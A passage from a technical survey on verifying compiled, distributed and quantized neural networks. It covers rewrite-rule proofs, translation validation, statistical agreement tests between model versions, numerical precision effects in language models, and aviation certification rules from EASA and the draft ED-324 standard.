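| ESBMC on C code | Trusted unless its code is part of the program | Trusted | Analysed, including library functions if their source is supplied | Trusted to follow standard rounding |
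| ACETONE | Trusted | Trusted | Open to review, with no proof of the outputs | Trusted |
| Lazy arithmetic in hardware (planned) | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted to use the lazy arithmetic correctly | Designed to match real numbers, but unproved |

Only the analysis of C code removes the kernels from the list, and it currently works only for very small networks. Developers of small devices can also depend less on input handling being correct. If the code that rescales a sensor reading is in C, they can put it in the same program as the network and state the property in terms of the original reading. ESBMC would then analyse both, although the larger formula would take longer to solve.

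All of these methods also assume that no bits flip in the stored weights. An engineer could include possible flips in the formula, as BFAVerifier does for quantized networks, but that would add cases to a problem that is already hard for software verifiers to solve.

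## Proving that a translation preserves the network

A proof about a C program or an ONNX file applies to the running network only if every later translation preserves its meaning. Engineers can prove this separately. If a verifier has shown that a property holds for a source network f, and somebody proves that the compiled version g satisfies g(x) = f(x) for every input x, then the property also holds for g. Nobody has to analyse g, which may be much larger and harder to read.

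Researchers prove such equalities in three ways.

| Method | What somebody proves | What the proof covers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified rewrite rules | Each rule that a compiler uses to change a network is correct | Every network to which the rules apply | It leaves out the compiler's other steps |
| Translation validation | The output of one compiler run means the same as its input | That run, however the compiler works inside | Every compilation needs a new check, which may time out |
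| Verified compiler | The compiler preserves the meaning of every program it accepts | Every program | Somebody has to write the compiler together with its proof |

### A rewrite rule and its side condition

A rewrite rule replaces one piece of a network with another that should give the same result. The algebraic simplifier in Google's XLA compiler has 175 such rules. According to *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the simplifier's developers relied on unit tests and deliberately narrowed some rules to avoid introducing bugs. The TensorRight system automatically proves such rules correct.

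One simple rule concerns padding. If a program adds l₁ zeros to the start of a row Y and then adds l₂ more, the compiler can add them all at once:

pad(pad(Y, l₁), l₂) ⇒ pad(Y, l₁ + l₂), provided that l₁ ≥ 0 and l₂ ≥ 0.

The condition matters because padding can be negative, which removes values instead of adding zeros. For the row (5, 6) with l₁ = −1 and l₂ = 1, the original program removes the 5, then adds a zero and returns (0, 6). The rewritten program adds −1 + 1 = 0 zeros and returns (5, 6).

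To prove the rule for a row, we compare the two results at an arbitrary position a, counting from zero.

- The original program returns Y[a − l₁ − l₂] if a ≥ l₂ and a − l₂ ≥ l₁, and otherwise 0.
- The rewritten program returns Y[a − l₁ − l₂] if a ≥ l₁ + l₂, and otherwise 0.

When l₁ is not negative, a ≥ l₁ + l₂ already implies a ≥ l₂, so the two results agree at every position.

### From any number of dimensions to a few solver queries

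The compiler also applies this rule to matrices, images and tensors of higher rank, where rank is the number of dimensions. In TensorRight's language, the user writes a rule with groups of dimensions instead of single ones, and each group can stand for any number of dimensions that play the same role. The padding rule needs only one group, and l₁ and l₂ become lists with one entry per dimension. Matrix multiplication needs several groups because it sums over only some dimensions.

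A proof that two programs are equivalent on tensors of one rank does not always extend to the next rank. Arora and colleagues compare a program that keeps the first half of the entries along each dimension, rounded up, with one that keeps every second entry. Both then write zeros over the block that starts at position 1 in every dimension, counting from 0. For the row (1, 2, 3), the programs keep (1, 2) and (1, 3), and both end with (1, 0). For a 3 × 3 matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), the first program returns the rows (1, 2) and (4, 0), while the second returns (1, 3) and (7, 0). Replacing one program with the other is therefore correct for rows but not for matrices.

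There are infinitely many ranks, so TensorRight calculates a rank beyond which no further checks are needed. Suppose the padding rule failed at some position in a three-dimensional tensor. Whether it fails depends on two conditions, a ≥ l₂ and a ≥ l₁ + l₂, each of which is true only if it holds in every dimension. A true condition stays true when we drop a dimension, and a false one stays false as long as we keep one dimension in which it fails. With two conditions, we need to keep at most two dimensions, so we can drop the third and still have a failure. Any failure at rank 3 or above therefore implies a failure at rank 2, so a proof for ranks 1 and 2 covers every rank.

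In general, the sufficient rank for a group is the number of such conditions plus the number of pairs of different positions at which the rule reads the same tensor. Pairs are included because dropping a dimension must not merge two positions that hold different values. A rule with several groups needs a check for every combination of ranks up to these limits.

For each combination, TensorRight treats the sizes, padding and position as unknown whole numbers, and the tensor as an unknown function from positions to values. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the side condition but make the two sides differ. If it proves that none exist, the rule holds for every size.

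### What TensorRight proved and left out

TensorRight could express 121 of the 175 rules and proved 115 of them. It proved 108 in under a second each, and the slowest took 23 seconds. For 110 rules, it needed to check only one combination of ranks. Two earlier automatic tools, TASO and PET, could express only 14 and 18 of the rules, and their proofs did not cover every rank and size.

TensorRight can also help developers extend a rule to more cases. One XLA rule merges padding into a convolution, but only when there is no padding between the elements. According to a comment in the code, the rule excludes the other case because it is difficult to handle. Arora and colleagues worked out the general formulas, and used TensorRight to prove them correct.

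Of the 54 rules that TensorRight could not express, 29 use operations that depend on how a tensor's values are laid out, such as reshape, which regroups the same values into a different shape. Most of the others need operators that the system or its solvers do not support. Of the six rules it could express but not prove, three timed out, mainly because they involve division or remainders, and the other three need facts about sums that the system lacks. For many rules that contain sums, the user has to supply a hint about which terms on the two sides of the rule correspond.

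The proofs cover the rules as someone wrote them in TensorRight's language. XLA applies its rules through separate C++ code, so if that code omitted a check of a side condition, the compiler would be wrong even though the proof was valid. Rewriting is also only one stage of compilation, and it accounts for a quarter of the fixes that Cano and colleagues counted.

### Validating one compilation

Translation validation treats the compiler as untrusted and compares its output with its input after each run. In ordinary software, Alive2 does this for optimizations in LLVM, a compiler framework used for many programming languages. It turns the program before and after an optimization into formulas, and a solver looks for a case in which the new program misbehaves. According to *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), Alive2 can time out on wide integers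 and long programs. In the paper's system, Trivet, a language model writes the proof and Lean checks it. Lean rejects incorrect proofs, so a mistake by the language model doesn't produce a false guarantee. One proof can cover loops and integers of any width.

*Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) cites a 2022 validator for tensor programs by Clément and Cohen, which works on Halide, a language for fast image-processing code. The graphs of large neural networks are harder to validate. Cano and colleagues sampled about 200,000 graphs from Google's production systems, and more than 40% had over 10,000 operations, even with each fused kernel counted as one operation.

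Several recent validators check how a framework splits a model among many chips. Suppose one output is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. One chip computes a₁b₁, another computes a₂b₂, and a communication step called an all-reduce adds the two products and gives both chips the sum. If the framework leaves out the all-reduce, each chip continues with a partial sum that has the right shape. If a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂ are all 1, both chips hold 1 instead of 2.

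*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) compares a complete training step on many GPUs with the same step on one imaginary device. It replaces every number with an unknown and uses a solver to prove that the two results are the same, even for large models.

The first technique cuts both graphs into stages at corresponding tensors. If each pair of stages gives matching outputs for matching inputs, the whole graphs match too.

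The second shrinks the tensors. A matrix multiplication repeats the same formula for every element of its output, so a proof about a small matrix can extend to a large one. The small version must keep at least two products in each sum, because a single product leaves no addition to check. Lu and colleagues prove that this extension is valid for the repetitive operations that make up most of a language model.

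In a test on 14 reproduced bugs, the tool detected each within a minute. It also found new faults in nnScaler, the framework on which it is built. In one case, nnScaler divided a text among several chips but did not divide the table of position codes to match, so every chip used the position codes for the beginning of the text.

A proof about a finished network holds however its weights were trained, so checking the deployed inference graph is more directly useful here. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that checks such graphs from two of Amazon's frameworks. Scalify uses an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. If a rule puts x + x and 2x in the same group, for example, larger expressions that differ only in that part also merge. If the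 final outputs of the two graphs end up in the same group, the graphs are equivalent.

Scalify needs only 25 general rules and reuses its results when a model repeats the same layer. It checked a 405-billion-parameter Llama model in under three minutes on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on this model, but Lu and colleagues report 8 hours. Scalify's and TrainVerify's times are not directly comparable, because Lu and colleagues checked a training step for 8,192 GPUs, while Zulkifli and colleagues checked inference for 32 processor cores.

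One of the bugs Scalify detected came from confusing reshaping with transposing. Reshaping a matrix with the rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) into three rows gives (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). Transposing it gives (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). Both results have the same shape, so the program runs without an error. Scalify missed two of the 19 known bugs because they arose outside the graph.

If Scalify's rules are correct, every graph it approves is correct, but it may fail to approve some correct graphs. Its developers wrote the rules by hand, and a system like TensorRight could in principle supply the missing proofs for some of them.

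### Comparing two implementations of the same model

A serving engine often has its own implementation of a model, so there may be no compiler run to validate. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares model implementations in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many developers use as a reference, with those in vLLM. The two libraries use different operators and can store the same weights in different layouts. vLLM also merges the whole attention calculation into one kernel whose internal steps do not appear in the graph.

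The tool Emerge runs both versions of a network on the same input and looks for intermediate tensors with matching values. It then proposes a rewrite rule that would explain each match. A solver tries to prove the rules that only rearrange tensors or do simple arithmetic. Emerge tests the other rules, including those for linear layers, softmax and the merged attention kernel, on random inputs. Its conclusion that two language models are equivalent therefore depends partly on tests.

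One of the new bugs was in vLLM's version of the first Qwen model. The model should rescale its attention once a text exceeds a certain length, but vLLM omitted this step, so tests on short texts would have passed. Emerge missed three known bugs, two of them in branches that the test inputs did not take. Tracing during export has the same weakness.

The table compares the three systems on the largest models they checked.

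| Source | What it compares | Largest model, in parameters | Time | Known bugs detected | New faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | A training step on many GPUs and on one device | 671 billion | 9 hours | 14 of 14 | 3 classes |
| Zulkifli and colleagues | Inference on many processor cores and on one | 405 billion | 2 min 37 s | 17 of 19 | 5 |
| Zhan and colleagues | Transformers and vLLM | 12 billion | 5 min 50 s | 10 of 13 | 8 |

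TrainVerify and Scalify do not examine the kernels that carry out the operations, so they miss faults there. Emerge runs the kernels, so it can expose a faulty one if the error appears on the inputs it tries. All three systems also depend on their own descriptions of some or all operators, and a mistake in one of those descriptions could hide a real difference. Lu and colleagues needed 32 hours to rewrite 40 operators in a form the solver could use.

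### Verified compilers

CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, translates C to assembly. Its developers proved that the assembly code behaves as the C source specifies, so users do not have to check each compilation. For a network on a small device, ESBMC could prove the property for the C program, and CompCert would carry it over to the assembly code, provided that both tools interpret C in the same way.

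Far fewer people have attempted this for tensor programs. Arora and colleagues describe ATL, a tensor language modelled on Halide, as one of the first successes. In 2022, Amanda Liu and colleagues used the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) to prove the correctness of rewrites that change a program's schedule, the order in which it calculates and stores values. For example, a schedule may process an image in small tiles so that intermediate results fit in fast memory. The proofs hold for tensors of any shape and cover reshape, which TensorRight cannot handle. In 2024, the team followed with a verified compiler for a functional tensor language. People have to guide these proofs, whereas TensorRight's are mostly automatic.

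Courant and Leroy published a related verified code generator in 2021. It uses the polyhedral model, which describes the steps of nested loops as points in a geometric shape so that a compiler can reorder them.

These compilers accept programs in their own languages, and XLA, TVM and TensorRT have no comparable proof. Lu and colleagues considered building a training system that would be correct by construction but judged it impractical, because it would depend on complex and often closed kernel and communication libraries and would probably lose speed and compatibility with existing software.

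### Equal over the real numbers, different on the chip

Many useful rewrites are exact only in real arithmetic. Consider the rule

ab + ac ⇒ a(b + c),

which saves a multiplication. Let a = 100, b = 1,000 and c = −999, and suppose the program uses fp16, whose largest value is 65,504. Both products on the left overflow, so the program adds infinity to minus infinity and gets an invalid result. The right-hand side gives 100, the correct answer. A compiler that applied the rule in the opposite direction would turn a working program into a broken one, although a proof over the real numbers approves both directions.

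Researchers therefore have to choose what "equal" means. The strictest choice is to require every bit to match, as CompCert does for C programs. Anything proved about the original network then holds for the translated one, but the compiler cannot reorder a floating-point sum or split one among several chips, which rules out many of the optimizations that make large models fast. Exact equality is easier for rules that only move values, such as the padding rule, because they do no arithmetic that could round. It is also easier for integer sums that don't overflow.

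A less strict choice allows the outputs to differ by at most δ on every input, which is the bound the margin condition needs. None of the three graph validators provides this bound. Emerge accepts values as matching if they agree within a tolerance of 0.01, but only on the inputs it runs. After it matches two intermediate tensors, it uses one value for both when it computes the next step. This keeps small differences from building up and causing false alarms, but it also removes the accumulated drift from the comparison, so its verdict does not bound how far the two models' final scores can differ.

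The third choice is equality over the real numbers only. Lu and colleagues chose it because rounding makes real bugs hard to tell from ordinary noise. The proof therefore does not cover rounding, overflow or the order of additions. Their tool also lets users exempt intentional approximations, such as when each chip in some image networks normalizes its own share of the batch instead of the whole batch. The tool can analyse the exact version instead, but the proof then describes a calculation that the chips do not perform.

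| System | Meaning of "equal" | What the guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| TensorRight | Real numbers for rules with fractional arithmetic, exact for rules that only move values | Rounding and overflow |
| TrainVerify | Real numbers | Rounding, overflow, exempted approximations and kernels |
| Scalify | Equivalent under its rewrite rules, with matching number formats | The size of rounding differences, and kernels |
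| Emerge | Proved by a solver for simple rules, tested within a tolerance for the rest | Untested inputs and accumulated drift |
| CompCert | Exact behaviour of the C program | Everything that happens before the C code exists |

A check over the real numbers can miss a miscompilation, such as the XLA kernel that skipped two conversions. Scalify is stricter because it compares number formats, and one of the known bugs it caught was a format mismatch. It would still have missed the XLA fault, which appeared only in the generated code.

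A proof of equality over the real numbers can still be half of a complete guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves a margin m for the source network f on a set of inputs, and a validator proves that the translated graph g equals f over the real numbers. Then g has the same margin. If somebody also proves that the running code stays within δ of g for every input in the set, the class cannot change as long as m > 2δ. The equality proof rules out errors such as a missing all-reduce or a wrong reshape, for which no useful δ exists, and the bound δ covers rounding.

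The rounding-error bound has to describe the translated graph, because fusion and splitting change where rounding happens. The standard formula for sums allows any order of additions, so its factor is still 0.00024 if eight chips each add 512 of a neuron's 4,096 products in fp32 and then combine their totals in fp32. The bound must also cover the extra rounding if the chips convert their totals to bf16 before sending them.

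Nobody can yet both check the translation of a large language model and bound its rounding error. Scalify checks a 405-billion-parameter model in minutes, but Murray's method for bounding the error certified nothing at fp16, even for small image classifiers.

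## Statistical tests of agreement between two versions

When nobody can prove that a network and its compiled or quantized version agree, developers can still run both on randomly chosen inputs and use the results to put an upper limit on how often they disagree. This is weaker than a proof that they agree on every input. The fuzzers described earlier also compare two versions, but they search for bugs and give no such limit.

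### How many inputs a test needs

If the two versions disagree on 1% of inputs, the chance of finding no disagreement on 100 independent inputs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the disagreement rate is below 1%.

To support the claim that the disagreement rate is at most θ, the tester needs enough draws that a higher rate would probably have produced a disagreement. If n draws produce none, the claim has 95% confidence once (1 − θ)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

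| Claimed limit θ | Draws needed at 95% confidence | Draws needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

These figures assume that no draw shows a disagreement. With one disagreement, the required number of draws rises from 2,995 to about 4,740. The confidence level describes the procedure. If the true disagreement rate is above θ, the test wrongly passes the pair at most 5% of the time.

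### Repeated looks and three verdicts

Testers often want to check results as they come in and stop early, which makes errors more likely. Suppose a tester wants to show that two versions disagree at a rate of at most 0.001. The tester accepts this claim if the first 2,995 draws contain no disagreement. If they contain exactly one, the tester continues to 4,740 draws and accepts if there are no others. A test with a single look at either point, allowing no disagreements at the first or one at the second, would have a 5% error rate. But if the true rate is just above 0.001, this tester accepts 5% of the time at the first look and another 2.6% at the second, for a combined error rate of 7.6%. Further looks would raise it again.

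*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for repeated looks at the data by fixing the number of looks in advance and dividing the permitted error among them. With a 1% error limit and 100 looks, each look has to use a 99.99% confidence interval. These intervals are wider, so the test needs more draws. A variant uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to hold at every look at once.

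The user chooses the threshold θ and a separation margin η, and the tool returns one of three verdicts. The last column uses the tool's usual settings, θ = 1% and η = 0.5%.

| Verdict | Claim about the disagreement rate | With the usual settings |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | At most θ | At most 1% |
| Reject | Above θ + η | Above 1.5% |
| Inconclusive | None | None |

If the true rate is 1.2%, both claims are false and the tool should return "inconclusive". It also returns this result when it reaches its maximum number of draws without enough evidence. A smaller η raises that maximum steeply, because the tool must distinguish rates that are closer together.

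Li, Zhang and colleagues checked the error limits on simulated data with known disagreement rates. In 10,000 runs, the tool never accepted a rate above θ + η or rejected one below θ. In 2,000 runs with rates between θ and θ + η, it gave one wrong verdict.

### Results for compiled image classifiers

The main experiment measured agreement around individual images. For each image, the tool made small random changes to it, ran every changed image through both the PyTorch network and its compiled version, and counted a disagreement if the predicted labels differed. The tests covered 21 combinations of network and dataset, with 20 inputs per combination, and used two compilers, TorchInductor and TensorRT.

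At θ = 0.001, the tool accepted 817 of the 840 cases, rejected 4 and was inconclusive on 19. The median case took 13,312 draws, and each draw ran both versions. Checking the results only once, at 99% confidence, would have taken 4,603 draws if none showed a disagreement. Much of the sampling is therefore due to allowing repeated checks.

A rejection does not prove that the compiler has a bug, since ordinary rounding can also change labels. Each acceptance has its own 1% error limit, so claiming that all 817 acceptances are correct requires a stricter limit for each.

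The results depend strongly on how far the random changes can move an image. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a stricter θ of 0.0001, the tool accepted 1 of 50 images at the full distance and all 50 when the distance was halved.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested int8 networks, but for robustness rather than agreement. They compared the int8 network's label for a changed image with the fp32 network's label for the original image. If both networks switch from "cat" to "dog" on the same changed image, that counts as a failure even though they agree. The tool measured a robustness radius for 397 of 400 images, but this result does not bound how often the int8 and fp32 versions disagree.

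### Faults that the test caught and missed

The researchers then tried the tool on two documented TensorRT faults. One replaced bilinear interpolation with nearest-neighbour interpolation, and the other gave wrong results in a form of attention that divides an image into windows. They also altered the weights of one ResNet-18 layer to imitate a miscompilation. Each row below covers the neighbourhoods of 30 images at θ = 0.001.

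| Compiled version | Ordinary test images whose label changed | Accepted | Inconclusive | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation fault | 52 of 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Interpolation fault repaired | 0 of 10,000 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Window-attention fault | 1,942 of 10,000 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| Window-attention fault avoided | 3 of 10,000 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights altered by 2% | 0 of 1,000 | 26 | 4 | 0 |
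| Weights altered by 20% | 1 of 1,000 | 9 | 5 | 16 |

A plain comparison on ordinary test images would also have exposed both TensorRT faults. The tool is more useful for the 20% alteration, which changed the label of only one in 1,000 ordinary images but led to rejections around 16 of the 30 images.

The window-attention fault changed 19% of ordinary labels, yet the tool accepted the faulty version around three images. Those verdicts are probably correct, because the fault had little effect near those images, but they give no assurance about other inputs. The 2% alteration raised the average disagreement rate from 0.00025 to 0.00038, still below θ. Detecting it would require a threshold of about 0.0003, barely above the unaltered version's rate.

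### A rare trigger that passes

A faulty kernel might give the wrong label only when three neighbouring pixels in the corner of a grey image all have the maximum value, 255. If the tester draws every pixel uniformly from 256 levels, one image in 256³, or about 17 million, triggers the fault, so a test with 2,995 draws passes 99.98% of the time. Passing is the correct result, because the disagreement rate on those random images is far below 0.001.

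Real photographs often have a bright sky in the corner. If 2% of them have three white pixels there, the versions disagree on 2% of photographs, 20 times the limit. An attacker who knows about the fault can make those three pixels white and trigger it every time. Drawing the test images from real photographs would solve the problem with bright skies but would not stop the attacker, because the guarantee limits how often failures occur and still allows them on particular inputs.

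The draws also have to be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one car journey show much the same scene, so they provide far less evidence than 3,000 frames from different journeys. Both versions must also give repeatable answers, and batch-dependent kernels can prevent this. When Li, Zhang and colleagues ran images singly instead of in batches of 256, 4 of TensorRT's 25,088 decisions on one small network changed, so their verdicts apply only to the batch size they tested.

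In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) use analysis instead of sampling. Their method bounds the difference between a network and its quantized or pruned version, then proves that the two networks' outputs are within ε of each other on at least a share γ of the inputs in a region. They consider worst-case checks too strict for many uses, because a version that deviates on 0.5% of inputs fails just like one that deviates on 10%. Their guarantee can be loose, though. In their worked example, the method guarantees agreement on 23.6% of inputs, although the bounds it starts from imply at least 78%. The guarantee still depends on the assumed distribution of inputs.

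### Labels, scores, probabilities or whole texts

For a classifier, the label is the obvious output to compare. Language models offer several choices, which can give very different disagreement rates.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models in bf16 and fp16 at temperature 0. Depending on the model and task, 49% to 100% of the answers differed somewhere in their text. On programming problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote identical text in both formats for only 26.2% of problems, but for 97.6% of problems the two programs either both passed or both failed the tests. Requiring identical text is therefore too strict if the user only cares whether the program works.

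Two versions of a model can have nearly the same accuracy but disagree on many answers. On 100 school mathematics problems, the same model scored 27% in bf16 and 28% in fp16, but 19 answers changed between right and wrong, with nine right only in bf16 and ten right only in fp16. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out that the flip rate adds the two kinds of change, while the change in accuracy subtracts one from the other. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains why the two kinds tend to cancel. Wrong answers usually have smaller margins, so they change more often, and enough of them become right to offset the right answers that become wrong.

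In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) warn against using the flip rate (the share of questions whose score changes between two versions) alone to judge whether a model has become worse. Rerunning Llama-3.1-8B flipped 1.3% of its scores on about 25,000 questions, and changing the hardware or serving software flipped up to 2.8%. Two 8-bit versions had similar flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second lost accuracy, by 0.79 points.

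Their test uses only the answers that flipped. If the two versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to help as to hurt. In the version that lost accuracy, roughly 1,240 answers became wrong and 1,040 became right. The probability of such a large imbalance by chance is about 1 in 59,000. This test can show whether a model has got worse, but not whether an earlier safety evaluation still applies. The other 8-bit version passed it even though 8.7% of its scores had changed.

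Comparing probabilities can reveal differences before any answer changes. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, measure the overlap between two versions' next-token probabilities by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each token and adding these up. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 and the quantized version gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the overlap is 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95. If the two versions' random sampling were coordinated to agree as often as possible, they would pick the same token 95% of the time.

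One 4-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept 99.9% of the original's average benchmark accuracy, but its overlap with the original was only 0.954, below the 0.99 that Helcig and colleagues require. Even at 0.99, about 95% of 300-token answers would differ somewhere, by the calculation used earlier for quantized models.

An average over tokens can also hide where the differences occur. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared a 16-bit model with its 3-bit version while both processed the same text. Their probabilities differed most at words such as "Wait" and "But", where the model may change its line of reasoning. A safety evaluation should therefore compare the decision that matters, such as whether the model refuses a request, as well as the average overlap.

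### Choosing the tolerance

The acceptable disagreement rate depends on how the system is used. At a limit of θ = 0.001, a service that makes a million decisions a day could have 1,000 disagreements a day and still meet the limit. The limit also has to allow for variation between runs of the original model. If rerunning a model flips 1.3% of its scores, the model would fail a test against itself at θ = 0.001, so the tester has to hold the deployment environment constant or choose a looser limit.

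A tolerance can also be too loose to be informative. Du and colleagues built a repair that recalculates the final scores in fp32 when the top two are nearly tied, and tested whether it lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. A model that started at 2.3% accuracy passed, but it could not have lost 5 points. The result for the Qwen model was more informative. Its accuracy was 11.7% before the repair and 11.0% after it, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −4.3 to +2.9 points, so a loss of 4 points remained possible.

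Comparing numerical outputs requires a tolerance for rounding. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of setting this tolerance for each operator. The first is to calculate a theoretical limit on the rounding error. The second is to run 50 inputs on several GPU types, record the differences and multiply them by 3. For transformers, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

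They then tried to change each network's top answer by adding errors that stayed within the tolerance. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this succeeded in 6% to 13% of attempts under the worst-case limits, at most 2.4% under limits that assume random rounding, and none under the measured tolerances. The measured tolerances raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs per model. But they were measured on only 50 inputs, so an honest computation on an unusual input could still exceed them and fail the check.

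## Certification rules for the deployed model

Aircraft and medical device makers usually need a regulator's approval before they sell safety-related software. Regulators must therefore decide whether evidence about a trained network still applies after engineers convert it to run on another computer, and whether the maker may later change the network.

### Trained model and inference model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described the evidence it expects in a concept paper, whose Issue 02 appeared in March 2024. The paper covers networks that assist or share tasks with people such as pilots and air traffic controllers. EASA already bases its conditions for individual projects on the paper, although it is not law.

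EASA distinguishes the trained model, which is in the training framework, from the inference model, which is the executable version for the target computer. Each step in converting the trained model to the inference model needs its own evidence.

| Step | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Removing gradients, changing the file format | A list of the steps and tools, and confirmation that behaviour stays the same |
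| Optimisation | Fixed-point arithmetic, Winograd convolution | The same, within tolerances set in advance |
| Development of the inference model | Writing and compiling the code | Compliance with existing aviation rules for software and hardware |
| Verification of the inference model | Tests on the target computer | Accuracy on the test data, stability, robustness and preserved properties |

An optimisation that affects the network's behaviour or performance has to go back to the learning stage. Fixed-point arithmetic nearly always changes the outputs slightly, so whether it counts as an implementation detail or a new model depends on the tolerance. An accuracy tolerance alone would be too weak, because quantization can invalidate a robustness result while barely changing accuracy, as Giacobbe and colleagues found.

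EASA therefore also asks applicants to list the properties that must be preserved and to verify that no transformation has harmed them. It expects this verification to require specific methods, such as formal proofs. It considers formal methods promising for robustness but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations.

Applicants must also assess how the training and target platforms differ, including in their mathematical libraries. They can skip this if they verify all of the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform. That exemption suits tests, which engineers can run again there, better than it suits proofs about the theoretical model.

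EASA wants tests both on the target computer and in the wider subsystem, connected to its sensors. Testing with the sensors could expose input-handling faults such as a wrong value range. The existing hardware guidance does not cover the "very complex interference mechanisms or non-deterministic pipelining" of GPUs, and EASA says GPUs will need their own guidance.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that an applicant who changes the development environment or the inference platform must carry out an impact analysis, which shows what has to be assessed again. A new compiler version would presumably require one even if the weights stayed the same.

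### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA presents them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not responded to the comments by 10 September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

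EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June. It adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with nobody present. EASA accepted comments until 12 August, and Issue 02 was still the latest final version in September.

### The draft standard, ED-324

EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, and SAE International, an engineering standards body, are writing a joint standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. According to Gauffriau and colleagues, its main aim for implementation is "semantics preservation", which requires the trained model to keep its meaning on the final hardware.

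*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes the development process in the draft of ED-324. Engineers traditionally draw aircraft development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through tests. ED-324 joins two Vs into a W. Engineers design, train and verify the model in the first V, then implement it and verify the implementation in the second. The two Vs meet at the machine learning model description, an unambiguous record of the network's operations and weights that does not depend on the training framework.

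SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines the standard's unit of assurance as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. A routine that resizes inputs would therefore be part of the assessed system, but most proofs leave it out.

The first issue will cover only supervised models that do not keep learning in service. It also excludes aviation's two most critical assurance levels, A and B, so it could not support a network whose failure might be catastrophic.

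The standard is late. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 working group page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the deployed artifact. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as precision, expected error and sensitivity to small input changes, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. The objection seems less applicable to EASA's concept paper, which requires tests of the inference model on its target platform.

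The FAA has begun with individual projects. In one, Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally intensive algorithm for recommending cruise altitudes with a small neural network. The pilot makes the decision, so the function is assigned a low assurance level, D. Collins described the network, its training and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on a method for showing compliance.

### Matching every bit or staying within a margin

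Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French research body ONERA distinguish two ways to show that the target model reproduces the trained one. Bit-accurate replication requires identical outputs, while the alternative allows differences up to a calculated limit.

Bit-accurate replication requires engineers to specify the network's formulas, the number formats, the order of every operation, and how the compiler assigns operations to hardware, including where it merges a multiplication with an addition. An ONNX file does not contain this much detail. It omits even some mathematical details, which the SONNX group is trying to add, and does not define what happens when a number overflows.

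If the two models match on every input, whatever engineers established about the trained model's outputs also holds for the target model. However, Valot and colleagues define the match over a set of sample inputs, so passing the test doesn't show that the models match on every input. Even an exact copy reproduces the training framework's rounding, so a proof about the theoretical model would still need to allow for rounding errors.

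The other method uses the margin between the trained model's performance and the required performance. In one of Valot and colleagues' examples, a network that estimates a helicopter's weight had an average error of 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, leaving a margin of 0.017. If every output of the target model is within 0.017 of the trained model's, the target model's average error cannot exceed 0.07.

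They repeated this calculation for eight measures of performance and kept the smallest allowance, 0.008. They then compared the outputs on 4,288 samples.

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| fp16 | 0.003 | Yes |
| bf16 | 0.02 | No |
| INT16 | 0.0004 | Yes |
| INT14 | 0.002 | Yes |
| INT12 | 0.02 | No |
| INT10 | 0.03 | No |

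The bit count alone does not determine the result. Three of these formats use 16 bits, and bf16 failed while fp16 and INT16 passed.

Only the fp32 version ran on an embedded processor, as C code compiled without optimisation. The researchers tested the other formats on an ordinary server. The available C generators did not support the network's recurrent layers, so the team had to rebuild even the fp32 model manually in another tool.

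A second network, which estimates the loads on an aircraft, also passed easily in fp32. The paper rejects bf16 and INT14 for this network, although it lists their largest differences as 0.01, below the limit of 0.015.

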